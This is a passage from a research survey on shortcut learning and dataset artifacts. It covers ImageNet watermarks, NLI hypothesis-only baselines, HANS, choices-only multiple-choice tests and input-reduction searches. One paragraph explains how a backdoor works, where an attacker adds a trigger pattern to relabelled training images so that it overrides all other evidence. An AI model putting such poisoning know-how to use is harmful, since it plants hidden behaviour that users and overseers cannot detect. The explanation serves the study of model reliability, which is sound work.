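3. Link each heatmap to those most similar to it, and divide the resulting network of links into clusters.
4. Use the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links to judge how many clusters there are. Each nearly separate cluster produces an eigenvalue close to zero, so a sudden jump after the fourth eigenvalue suggests four clusters.

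A person then looks at a few examples from each cluster. SpRAy found four clusters for the Fisher-vector classifier's horse images: horses with riders, hurdles, tags in portrait pictures and tags in landscape pictures. The same analysis of the unedited photographs did not separate the tagged ones, because the tag covers so few pixels.

The tag produced two clusters, which also points to a weakness in SpRAy. Hinns and Martens object that it groups heatmaps more by where the highlighted area is than by what it contains. When they placed small images in four different positions, SpRAy clustered them by position. A watermark that can appear anywhere in the frame might therefore not form its own cluster.

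SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two classifiers. The network needs square images, so the researchers had filled the empty strips beside each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For an aeroplane in a clear sky, this produced plain blue bands, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

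They checked it by filling the strips in other ways. On aeroplane images, random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, while sky blue lowered it much less. On images without aeroplanes, plain strips raised the score, especially at the top and bottom, where photographs of aeroplanes usually show sky. These tests establish that the padding contributed to the score, but not that it was sufficient or necessary, because the researchers reported average changes in the score and not how often the answer changed.

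### Chinese watermarks and cardboard boxes

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to search ImageNet, which has more than a million images. ImageNet's best-known artifact is a watermark in Chinese characters on many training images of the class "carton". Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, report that the characters are the names of carton factories or their contact persons. None of the carton images in ImageNet's validation set has the watermark, and ResNet50 classified only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% across all classes.

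Li and colleagues ran an insertion test on the whole validation set. They printed a transparent watermark in the middle of every image, using the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times over, and compared each model's answers before and after. Four of their models show the pattern:

| Model | Accuracy without watermark | Change in accuracy, all classes | Change in accuracy, carton images | Change in average probability of "carton", all images |
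|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +40 points | +7.56 points |
| ResNet50, trained on restyled images | 60.1% | −17.3 points | +52 points | +4.91 points |
| ViT-L/16, a larger network | 79.6% | −6.2 points | +34 points | +0.82 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on captioned web images | 72.7% | −4.9 points | +12 points | +0.03 points |

The gain on carton images is the more convincing evidence about cartons. ResNet50's accuracy on them rose from 48% to 88%, even though an obstruction should make boxes harder to recognise. The fall in overall accuracy is the most dramatic result, but it is weak evidence about cartons because text across the middle of a picture can hide the object or suggest some other class.

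Even so, the watermark was rarely sufficient for "carton". ResNet50's average probability for that class rose from 0.07% to about 7.6% over all images, so at most about 15% of them can have received a carton probability of one half or higher. The watermark often supplied the missing evidence when the image showed an actual box. It sometimes also led the model to answer "carton" for other objects, such as a goldfish, but most of ResNet50's lost accuracy must have come from other wrong answers.

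Anders and colleagues offer a reason to expect this. They contrast natural artifacts with backdoors, in which an attacker adds a trigger pattern to training images of other classes and changes their labels to the attacker's target. Only the trigger then indicates the label, so the model has to learn that it outweighs everything else. A factory's watermark, by contrast, appears on pictures that also show a box, so training never requires the model to predict "carton" from the watermark alone.

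The CLIP result matters because CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of web images and their captions. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton images in LAION, the dataset used to train some versions of CLIP, so a bigger dataset had not removed the correlation. But the effect was small, since ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class and a gain of 12 points means six more carton images classified correctly.

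### Sensitive classes beyond "carton"

In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested whether the Chinese watermarks affected other ImageNet classes. They added seven random common characters at a random position to each of 998 images, making separate copies for Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and for digits. They then ran the images through 20 widely used networks trained on ImageNet.

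For each of a network's 1,000 class outputs, they calculated an AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked image scores higher for that class than a randomly chosen clean one. Some classes had AUCs far below 0.5 because the watermark lowered their scores. To count both increases and decreases, the researchers used d = max(A, 1 − A), where A is the AUC, so classes with AUCs of 0.1 and 0.9 count as equally sensitive.

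Nearly all the networks had outputs that were highly sensitive to Chinese characters. GoogLeNet had the most, 285 out of 1,000. The affected classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", none of which has an obvious connection with Chinese text. Sensitivity to the other scripts was lower and occurred mainly in classes where text belongs, such as "web site" and "book jacket". This contrast is good evidence that the Chinese watermarks in the training data caused the sensitivity, since a general ability to detect writing would not explain its presence in classes such as "broom".

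But a watermark can't necessarily make the network predict all 285 sensitive classes. Suppose a network's "broom" score lies between −2 and 0 on clean images, and a watermark adds 3 to it. Every watermarked image then scores above every clean one, so the AUC is 1. If the correct class usually scores about 10, though, the network still rarely predicts "broom". The AUC compares one class's score across images, whereas a watermark is sufficient for a class only if that class outscores the others on the same image. The count of 285 also depends on the threshold for d, and it includes classes that the watermark makes less likely.

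Sensitivity to watermarks below the output layer still matters when developers reuse a network for another task, because they often keep its internal features and retrain only the last layer. The new classifier can then inherit features that respond to watermarks. Bykov and colleagues adapted the DenseNet-161 network to a different photograph collection and greatly reduced the new classifier's sensitivity to Chinese characters by leaving out the 0.5% of features most sensitive to them. They could leave out up to 10% of features without a significant loss of accuracy.

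### Several shortcuts in one model

Li and colleagues mainly claim that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another. The ResNet50 in the table's second row was trained on images repainted in different styles, which discourages a model from identifying objects by texture. It gained 52 points from the watermark on carton images, compared with 40 for the ordinary ResNet50. But the watermark affected it less by the table's other two measures, so whether it relied more on watermarks depends on the measure.

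For a more controlled test, Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, in which a model must tell city cars from country cars. Each picture shows a car against a background with another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training images, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both are wrong in only 0.25% of the images. Many existing remedies reduced the errors caused by one clue but increased those caused by the other. Li and colleagues' own method, which trains on edited versions of all the known clues together, avoided this.

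*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation that does not require the second shortcut to become stronger. In its simplified setup, each clue adds its strength if it supports the correct answer and subtracts it otherwise, and the model is right if the total is positive. Say the car has strength 1, the background 2 and the object beside the car 1.5. For a city car on a city street beside a cow, the total is 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5, so the model is right. If retraining removes the influence of the background, the total becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the model is wrong because the street no longer offsets the cow, whose strength is unchanged.

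In the worst case, when both clues are wrong, the total still improves, from −2.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that in this model, suppressing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy in the worst-performing group, although it can lower accuracy in others. In simulations, the direction of the change in accuracy matched the theory 99.4% of the time, and deep networks trained on images with four added shortcuts followed the predicted pattern. So an increase in errors from one clue after a repair doesn't by itself prove that the model relies on that clue more than before.

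Alavi's model also shows how testing one feature at a time can fail. If the car has strength 2 and the two clues have strength 1.5 each, the total is 5 when all three agree. Reversing one clue lowers the total to 2, and the answer stays correct. Reversing both lowers it to −1, which makes the answer wrong. An auditor who changed only the background, and then only the object, would see no wrong answers and might conclude that neither clue mattered.

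Replacing one clue with its opposite also combines a removal and an insertion. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) does this on UrbanCars by swapping the background for one of the opposite type while keeping the car and the object. The pictures consist of separate layers, so the swap needs no artificial retouching. But if the model's answer changes, the swap cannot show whether the cause was losing the old background or gaining the new one.

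*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit method that looks for several patterns of shortcut use in the same model. It compares the audited model's heatmaps with those of a model trained on balanced data and a model trained to recognise a suspected attribute, such as the background or a person's gender. After allowing for the balanced model, it counts regions shared by the audited model and the attribute model as shortcut evidence. It then groups images in which this evidence appears in similar places. Unlike SpRAy, which leaves a person to decide which clusters are shortcuts, this method can make that distinction itself, but only for an attribute that the auditor already suspects and has labels for.

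Achara and colleagues tested it on five datasets where they had deliberately made one attribute predict the label. The groups differed in where the evidence appeared and in their error rates, which a single average map would have hidden. However, the groups reflect different ways that one attribute showed up, not independent artifacts. When the researchers masked the shortcut regions, accuracy often stayed the same or improved, but the gap between the best and worst subgroups sometimes grew. They caution that masking makes the images unlike the training data.

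### Newer vision-language models

CLIP's response to the carton watermark was found in models available in 2022, so it does not settle whether vision-language models from 2025 and 2026 still respond to watermarks or overlaid text. There is evidence that such models depend on other incidental cues. *SpurLens* (2025) had GPT-4 suggest 32 possible spurious cues for each of 100 ImageNet classes, and measured how much better multimodal models recognised an object when a cue was present. For the tench, a freshwater fish, the largest gap was 22 percentage points for Llama 3.2, with reeds as the cue, and 5.3 points for GPT-4o-mini. For the great white shark, GPT-4o-mini had a gap of 14 points, with other fish as the cue.

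Reporting the largest of 32 gaps exaggerates the typical effect, since some gaps will be large by chance. The photographs with and without reeds may also differ in other ways, such as how clearly the tench is visible. Pasting reeds into a picture without a tench would test whether reeds are enough to make the model predict a tench. The same experiment with a watermark would answer the open question about text.

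## Language and multimodal tests answered from part of the input

In text, an artifact can be a habit of the people who wrote the data. The best-studied cases come from natural language inference (NLI), where a model reads two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*. Assuming the premise is true, the model labels the pair *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if it could be either.

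The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) of 2015 contains about 570,000 labeled pairs. Its creators took the premises from captions of Flickr photographs and paid crowd workers to write three hypotheses for each, one definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For entailment, the worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock," which drops everyone's gender and makes the number vague. For neutral, the worker added that the woman sells the sticks to help provide for her family. For contradiction, the worker used the word "not" to say that she takes no money for them.

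All three hypotheses are correct. But if thousands of workers save time in the same ways, "not" predicts contradiction and a clause about someone's purpose predicts neutral, whatever the premise is. Workers also contradicted various activities by writing that the person was asleep, and contradicted dog pictures by mentioning a cat. Neutral hypotheses tended to be long because workers added details, while entailed hypotheses tended to be short.

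Some of the workers' habits may come from their instructions. These included a sample premise about two dogs running through a field, with an entailed hypothesis about animals outdoors and a neutral one in which puppies run "to catch a stick". "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in the finished corpus.

### Predicting the label from the hypothesis alone

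In a partial-input test, a model must answer without part of the input that the task should require. For NLI, researchers usually withhold the premise and train a new model on the hypotheses and labels. Gururangan and colleagues did this with fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words as features. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent label. On MultiNLI, a similar corpus with premises from many kinds of text, it reached 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most frequent label.

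Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network to run the same kind of test on ten datasets. In some datasets, people wrote the hypotheses. In others, people only judged pairs that came mostly from automatic methods. Researchers made the rest by converting data from another language task.

| Dataset | Source of the pairs | Most frequent label | Hypothesis only |
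|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | people wrote the hypotheses | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | people wrote the hypotheses | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SciTail | people judged the pairs | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| JOCI | people judged the pairs | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| SICK | people judged the pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | people judged the pairs | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | people judged the pairs | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SPR | converted from another task | 65.4% | 86.6% |
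| FN+ | converted from another task | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| DPR | converted from another task | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The hypothesis was informative in six of the ten datasets, and most informative in the two whose hypotheses people had written. Poliak and colleagues looked for the words responsible by calculating how often hypotheses containing a given word had a given label. In one portion of SNLI, "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction. But each such word is rare. Gururangan and colleagues found that none of the five words most indicative of contradiction in SNLI appeared in more than 3.2% of the contradictions, so the 67% accuracy must come from many small cues.

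A high score shows that the hypothesis alone predicts the label in this dataset. This usually means that there is an artifact, but the cause still needs checking. Hypotheses in the SPR dataset make claims such as "Experts were sentient", and the network could use the fact that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such world knowledge is not strictly wrong, although it does not test inference from a premise. The cue in the FN+ dataset is less legitimate. Its creators made hypotheses by replacing a word, which often produced bad grammar when the replacement didn't fit, and the network apparently learned to label ungrammatical hypotheses as not entailed.

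### Easy and hard examples

Because these tests involve training a new model, they provide evidence about the dataset, not about models that read both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues tried to draw conclusions about such models by splitting the test set. They called an example *easy* if fastText labeled it correctly from the hypothesis alone and *hard* if it did not. They then tested three leading NLI models of the time, which had been trained on full pairs.

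| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

Easy examples make up 67% of the SNLI test set, so they would supply most of the correct answers for almost any model. For DAM they supplied about 73%. Such a majority is therefore weak evidence that the models rely heavily on artifacts, though Gururangan and colleagues drew that conclusion from it. FastText got every hard example wrong, but these models got around 70% of them right, so they must have used something that fastText did not, most likely the premise.

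The drop of about 20 points on SNLI's hard examples is better evidence that models rely on artifacts, but those examples may also be harder in themselves. A contradiction without the usual negation may require subtler reasoning, so it could be harder even for a model that uses no shortcut.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies AI judges that look for the error in a failed AI agent's record, points out that accuracy on hard examples counts only gains, the cases that a model gets right and a simple predictor gets wrong. This score omits losses, the cases that the model gets wrong and the simple predictor gets right. The difference in overall accuracy between the two equals gains minus losses. For DAM on SNLI, gains were about 23% of all examples and losses about 5%, so DAM beat fastText by 18 points.

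Training only on hard examples might not help. Gururangan and colleagues note that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, making it an artifact for those labels.

### Patterns that need both sentences

A low score on a partial-input test doesn't prove that a dataset is free of artifacts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with two constructed datasets. The first contains three copies of every SNLI example, each with a different label and with its premise replaced by the name of that label. Every hypothesis appears equally often with each label, so a model that sees only the hypothesis can't do better than chance, but a model that also sees the premise can read the answer there.

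Testing the premise alone would expose that trick, so the second dataset hides the label from both tests. Feng and colleagues added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

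Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone gives any information about the label, but the two together determine it. For a model that has learned this rule, the certificate would be the pair of code words, so a search for spurious certificates in only one of the sentences would miss it.

To look for a natural equivalent, Feng and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, on three versions of SNLI. Its accuracy was 88.3% with full pairs, 70.1% with hypotheses alone, and 74.6% with the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise. The 4.5-point gain from adding the noun equals 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. In one of those errors, the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying, and the added noun was "camera". With the noun, the model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because captions that end in "camera" often describe someone smiling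 at it.

Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the noun looks useless to a person. The label seems right for this task, since the word "camera" doesn't contradict anything, although the cue reflects how people pose for photographs. The experiment also used newly trained models, so it doesn't show that the BERT model given full pairs used the noun this way.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether models trained on full premise-hypothesis pairs assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of its words. This rule wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor." A hypothesis-only model can't learn the rule, because it depends on both sentences. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 examples support the rule and only 261 contradict it.

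The researchers also tested two narrower rules. Under the first, a premise entails any unbroken string of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply that the actor danced. Under the second, a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply that the artist slept. Their test set, HANS, has 10,000 template-generated examples for each of the three rules, and each rule gives the right answer on half of its examples.

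McCoy and colleagues trained four models, including BERT, on MultiNLI. All four did well on its test set and on the HANS examples where the rules work. Where the rules fail, most accuracies were below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT got 39% right when the premise joined two people with "and" (the actor and the doctor saw the artist, so the actor saw the doctor), but 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object.

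The models' scores on HANS, far below chance, are strong evidence that they used word overlap, since models that were merely confused by the sentences would be right more often. Unlike a partial-input test, HANS shows that trained models follow a rule, but it can only test for rules that someone already suspects.

HANS also shows that a certificate can hide a model's mistake. If the certificate consists of "doctor", "paid" and "actor" in both sentences, those words look like the right evidence, but the list does not show that the model ignored how the sentences arrange them.

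### Changing the premise and keeping the hypothesis

If a model gives the same label to a hypothesis whatever the premise, the hypothesis is a sufficient set for that label. One can test this by replacing the premise with another real sentence. Deleting the premise is the more obvious test, but Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) object in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that a model trained on pairs has never seen a lone hypothesis, so its answer may only reflect the strange input. Masked images have the same problem.

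In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, which reached 70% accuracy on SNLI from part of the input and 91% from all of it. They chose 300 SNLI examples that a partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly, because these were the most likely to contain artifacts. They then edited each premise by hand so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise has her walking the ox in a green field, and the edited one has the ox carrying her through the Sahara, which changes the label from contradiction to entailment.

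A model that relied entirely on the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong. RoBERTa averaged about 73% on the edited examples, so it clearly used the premise. It was best at changing from contradiction to entailment (90%) and worst at changing from neutral to entailment (42%, or 21 of 50 examples). It may have done worst there because it treats the added details and motives in neutral hypotheses as a sign of "neutral" even when the new premise confirms them. The drop from 91% to 73% is also consistent with some reliance on artifacts, though the edited examples could simply be harder. In a second experiment, Srikanth and Rudinger used 300 examples from a related task, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, and RoBERTa got about 75% right.

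Elazar and colleagues automated the replacement so that they could test more models and datasets. They took examples a model had labeled "entailment" or "contradiction" and replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so the correct label is neutral and the model should change its answer. The researchers checked 50 such pairs from MultiNLI by hand, and all were neutral. They left out SNLI because only 70% of the pairs they checked from it were neutral. SNLI's premises are photo captions, and its labels treat "a man" in both sentences as the same man where possible, so even random pairs often contradict each other.

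When the premise was replaced with an unrelated one, models trained on MultiNLI changed between 46.9% and 81.8% of their answers and kept the other 18% to 53%. Where they kept the original label, the hypothesis was enough to preserve it against the new premise. On RTE, a smaller NLI dataset with weaker hypothesis cues, the models changed at least 97% of their answers. NLI models therefore ignore the premise in some cases but not in others.

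Elazar and colleagues' test comes close to measuring how often the hypothesis is a sufficient set when the premise is replaced with random real ones, but they tried five premises per hypothesis and reported only averages. If a model keeps 30% of its answers, a few hypotheses may determine the label every time, or many may determine it occasionally. Getting a certificate from a sufficient hypothesis also requires searching it for a smaller sufficient set, to find the words that matter.

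A strong cue in the data did not reliably mean that models used it. In three reading-comprehension datasets, partial-input models beat the most frequent answer by 32 to 71 points, yet full-input models changed more than 95% of their answers after a replacement. It was safer to infer from a weak cue that models did not rely on it, since full-input models nearly always changed their answers where partial-input models gained less than 10 points.

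To reduce reliance on part of the input, Elazar and colleagues added randomly paired sentences labelled "neutral" to the training data for T5-large, a Google language model. The share of MultiNLI answers it changed rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, with no loss of accuracy. Showing GPT-3 more examples in the prompt raised its accuracy but lowered the share of answers it changed, from 92.9% with no examples to 62.0% with nine. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised the benchmark, though memorisation alone would not explain why it changed so many more answers without the examples.

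A model can pass this test and still use a shortcut. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model that relies on word overlap will do very well, because two random sentences share few words. The same model would fail HANS.

### Sentence pairs written by language models

Developers now often have language models write training and test data, but this may not remove the kinds of artifacts that crowd workers introduce. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B the same instructions as SNLI's crowd workers and had each model write hypotheses for a third of the training premises. BERT trained on the hypotheses alone reached 96% accuracy on GPT-4's data, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the human-written data.

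Wrong labels do not explain the high scores. The researchers checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of those in the human data. Someone reviewing GPT-4's pairs one at a time would have found them excellent, because the artifact is only visible across many examples. "Swimming in a pool" appeared more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's training set of 133,629 pairs, in hypotheses meant to contradict the premise. If a third of the pairs were contradictions, more than a fifth of those contained the phrase.

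In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), Proebsting and Poliak add that a simple classifier using only ten words correctly labelled more than 60% of each model's hypotheses, whereas with ten words from the human data it did barely better than always guessing the most frequent label. The cues in the machine-written data are therefore stronger and more concentrated. This should make spurious certificates shorter and easier to recognise, at least for a model that learns to use them.

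The language models' hypotheses also seem to share some patterns with human-written ones. A BERT model trained only on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, higher than on new human-written ones. GPT-4 may have learned these patterns from SNLI or similar text, or the instructions may encourage the same easy solutions in any writer. Some telltale words, such as "Someone" in Llama's neutral hypotheses, appeared in the prompt's example. The researchers deliberately used unfiltered output, so the figures don't describe datasets whose creators screened for such repetition.

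### Multiple-choice questions without the question

Many benchmarks for language models consist of multiple-choice questions. A partial-input test for these benchmarks hides the question and shows only the options. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four open models this way on ARC (school science), MMLU (mostly academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always picking the most frequent answer letter. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where it reached 58.5% accuracy.

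The hypothesis-only NLI models had trained on thousands of partial-input examples, but these models saw only 5 to 25 examples in the prompt. They must therefore have learned most of what they used before seeing the prompt, and it could be a general cue, a memory of the test or a real ability. The researchers designed a separate test for each explanation.

One test for memorisation removed any information that distinguished the options, for example by putting the correct answer in all four positions, and asked the models for the letter. Only a model that remembered the letter could do well. The models almost never scored higher than they would have by always choosing the most frequent letter, so they had probably not memorised the questions in that exact form. The test would miss a model that remembered the answer's content but not its letter.

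To test whether an option alone revealed if it was correct, the researchers showed the options one at a time and asked whether each was correct. A model that accepted three options, including the correct one, scored 1/3, its chance of then guessing right. It scored 0 if it accepted only wrong options and 1/4 if it rejected all four. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, so they must have used relations among the options, such as one being the odd one out. On HellaSwag, two of the models scored higher with single options. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style is a likely artifact.

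The last explanation is that a model infers the question from the options. The researchers had each model write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. This was about as accurate as answering from the options directly, and more accurate than answering an unrelated question in 11 of 12 cases. Among 43 ARC items for which LLaMA-2 had written an answerable question and picked the correct option, 42% of its questions meant the same as the original. Inferring the question takes knowledge and reasoning, so it is hard to call it a shortcut in the same sense as noticing the word "not". But it can't explain all of the models' success, since most of the questions examined differed in meaning from the originals.

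None of this shows that models ignore the question when they have it. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tested that by pairing existing questions that could share the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but had different answers. A model that used only the options could do no better than chance on such pairs. Across 12 models, rankings on the resulting 820 questions were very similar to rankings on the original benchmarks (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.88 and 0.91 in two versions of the test). So the leading models did not owe their positions to cues in the options. This is weaker evidence that no model relied on those cues, because rankings would also stay the same if every model relied on them to a similar degree.

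### Reasoning models and the missing question

Newer models still do well on multiple-choice tests when they see only the answer options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models this way on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing gives about 25%. Letting the models reason before answering improved these scores in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, but it helped in most when they also had the question.

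The models' written reasoning offers some evidence of how they chose answers without seeing the question. Balepur and colleagues classified the strategies in 180 ARC traces from three models. Some were shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones, identified what the options had in common or guessed the question. Shallow strategies were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original in 83% of the cases where it answered correctly and 9% of those where it didn't.

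A model that guesses the question correctly will usually answer it correctly too, so the contrast between 83% and 9% is less informative than it looks. A correct guess also doesn't show that the model inferred the question, since it might have remembered it on seeing the options. No guess repeated the original wording exactly, which makes memory less likely but doesn't rule it out. The model's written traces may not reflect the real cause of its answers either. They did mention obvious cues that the researchers had added to the options, such as duplicates, but the researchers treat the traces only as soft evidence.

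Editing an item gives firmer evidence. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle, which was now the odd one out but the wrong answer. This is one illustrative item, but it shows that the model picked the engine because it was the odd one out, and it suggests how to repair the question.

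*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in benchmarks, automates part of this analysis. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer each item from the options alone and then guess the question, with a majority vote to reduce the variation between models. The toolkit flags an item if they answer correctly but their question doesn't match the original. This is more selective than flagging every item that models can solve without the question, but it would still flag an item that the models solved by recognising three options as factually false. Balepur and colleagues count that among the less problematic strategies. The toolkit would also pass an item whose question the models had memorised.

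Developers can instead measure how much signal the answer options carry by training a model on the options without the questions. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reached high accuracy on popular benchmarks when trained this way. As with hypothesis-only training, this is evidence that the benchmarks contain such signal, but not that other models use it.

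*Auditing Failure Attribution* proposes testing a language model judge by moving a suspected cue to another place in the record of an agent's run while leaving the error where it is. If the judge's answer changes, the cue must be the reason, since nothing else has changed. The researchers also measure the judge's accuracy after the edit, because a judge may depend on a cue without following it to its new place.

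### Questions about images without the right image

Feng and colleagues note that a model can answer many of the questions in VQA, a large collection of questions about photographs, without seeing the image. An artifact in the question may reveal the answer, but ordinary knowledge also helps. For example, a model can guess that a banana is yellow because most bananas are.

Elazar and colleagues tested two models that had trained on VQA with the images, BLIP and ViLT. They replaced either the image or the question with a random one from the dataset:

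| Model | Answers changed, new image | Answers changed, new question |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 65.1% | 89.6% |
| ViLT | 63.6% | 89.3% |

More than a third of the answers stayed the same when the models saw an unrelated photograph, so for those answers the question was enough. Elazar and colleagues describe the models as more attentive to images than to text, but by their own measure the models were more attentive to text. Some of the unchanged answers were correct for both photographs. When the researchers checked 25 image swaps by hand, the original answer was still correct in four, mainly because the answer to a yes/no question was "no" for both photographs. The sample is too small for a precise correction, but it suggests that such cases explain only some of the unchanged answers.

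Here too, the results depended on the benchmark. On NLVR2, where a model must decide whether a statement about two photographs is true, the same kinds of model changed 93% to 96% of their answers, whichever part of the input the researchers replaced.

The cause of a correct answer is especially hard to identify in medical questions, because the text often includes real diagnostic evidence. Suppose a question describes a tall young man with sudden chest pain and breathlessness, includes an X-ray, and lists a collapsed lung among the options. A model that answers correctly without the X-ray may have exploited the way the options are written, remembered the question from its training data, or reasoned from the symptoms as a doctor would. Its score without images isn't enough to tell which. Rewriting the options would test whether the model relied on how they were written, and a new case with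 the same symptoms would test whether it had remembered the question.

Neither change would show whether the model uses the X-ray when it has one. To test that, an examiner could keep the text and replace the X-ray with one of healthy lungs. If the model still reports a collapsed lung, the text was sufficient for that answer, even if the model reasoned sensibly from the symptoms.

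## Searches for the smallest input that keeps a prediction

A search program removes the words or pixels that matter least to a model's prediction, checks that the prediction stays the same, and repeats until almost nothing is left. The model's own answers therefore determine what is removed, whereas in a partial-input test the examiner decides in advance which part to withhold, such as the premise or the X-ray. What remains after a search is roughly a certificate, and it may contain an artifact that nobody suspected. Often, though, it is one stray word or some scattered pixels, and researchers disagree about how to interpret such results.

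### Removing words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced a search called *input reduction*. (Three of them later built the SNLI versions with code words.) They measure a word's importance by how much the model's confidence in its original answer falls when they delete the word. The search has three steps:

1. Calculate the importance of every remaining word.
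2. Delete the least important one.
3. If the answer is unchanged, go back to step 1. Otherwise, restore the last word and stop.

Deleting each word in turn to measure its importance takes up to 78 queries for a 12-word question. Feng and colleagues instead estimated all the importances at once from the gradient, which measures how the model's confidence responds to small changes in each word's numerical representation. This needs only one forward and one backward pass per deletion, and they report that the gradient method picked the same words. To find even shorter inputs, they considered up to five alternative deletions at each step.

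They tried this on SQuAD, where a model answers a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph, and on SNLI and VQA. They shortened only the question or hypothesis and left the paragraph, premise or image intact. The shortened text averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. The search reduced one SQuAD question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", to "did", and the model gave the same correct answer with its confidence up from 0.78 to 0.91.

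Input reduction guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that the remaining input is as short as possible. The search stops the first time the answer changes, although deleting more words might have brought the original answer back. Some of the remaining words may also be unnecessary, because deleting the least important word can change the answer even when deleting another word would not. With three possible labels, this can happen when deleting the other word splits the lost confidence between the two other labels.

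The word "did" is also sufficient only together with the paragraph. *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (Longpre, Lu and DuBois, 2020) applied input reduction to newer models and found that the most common reduced question on SQuAD was an empty one, at 40%. In those cases the paragraph alone determined the model's answer, so the result belongs with the partial-input findings. A leftover "did" may likewise be more a sign that the model barely needed the question than a clue to the answer.

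### Removing pixels and putting them back

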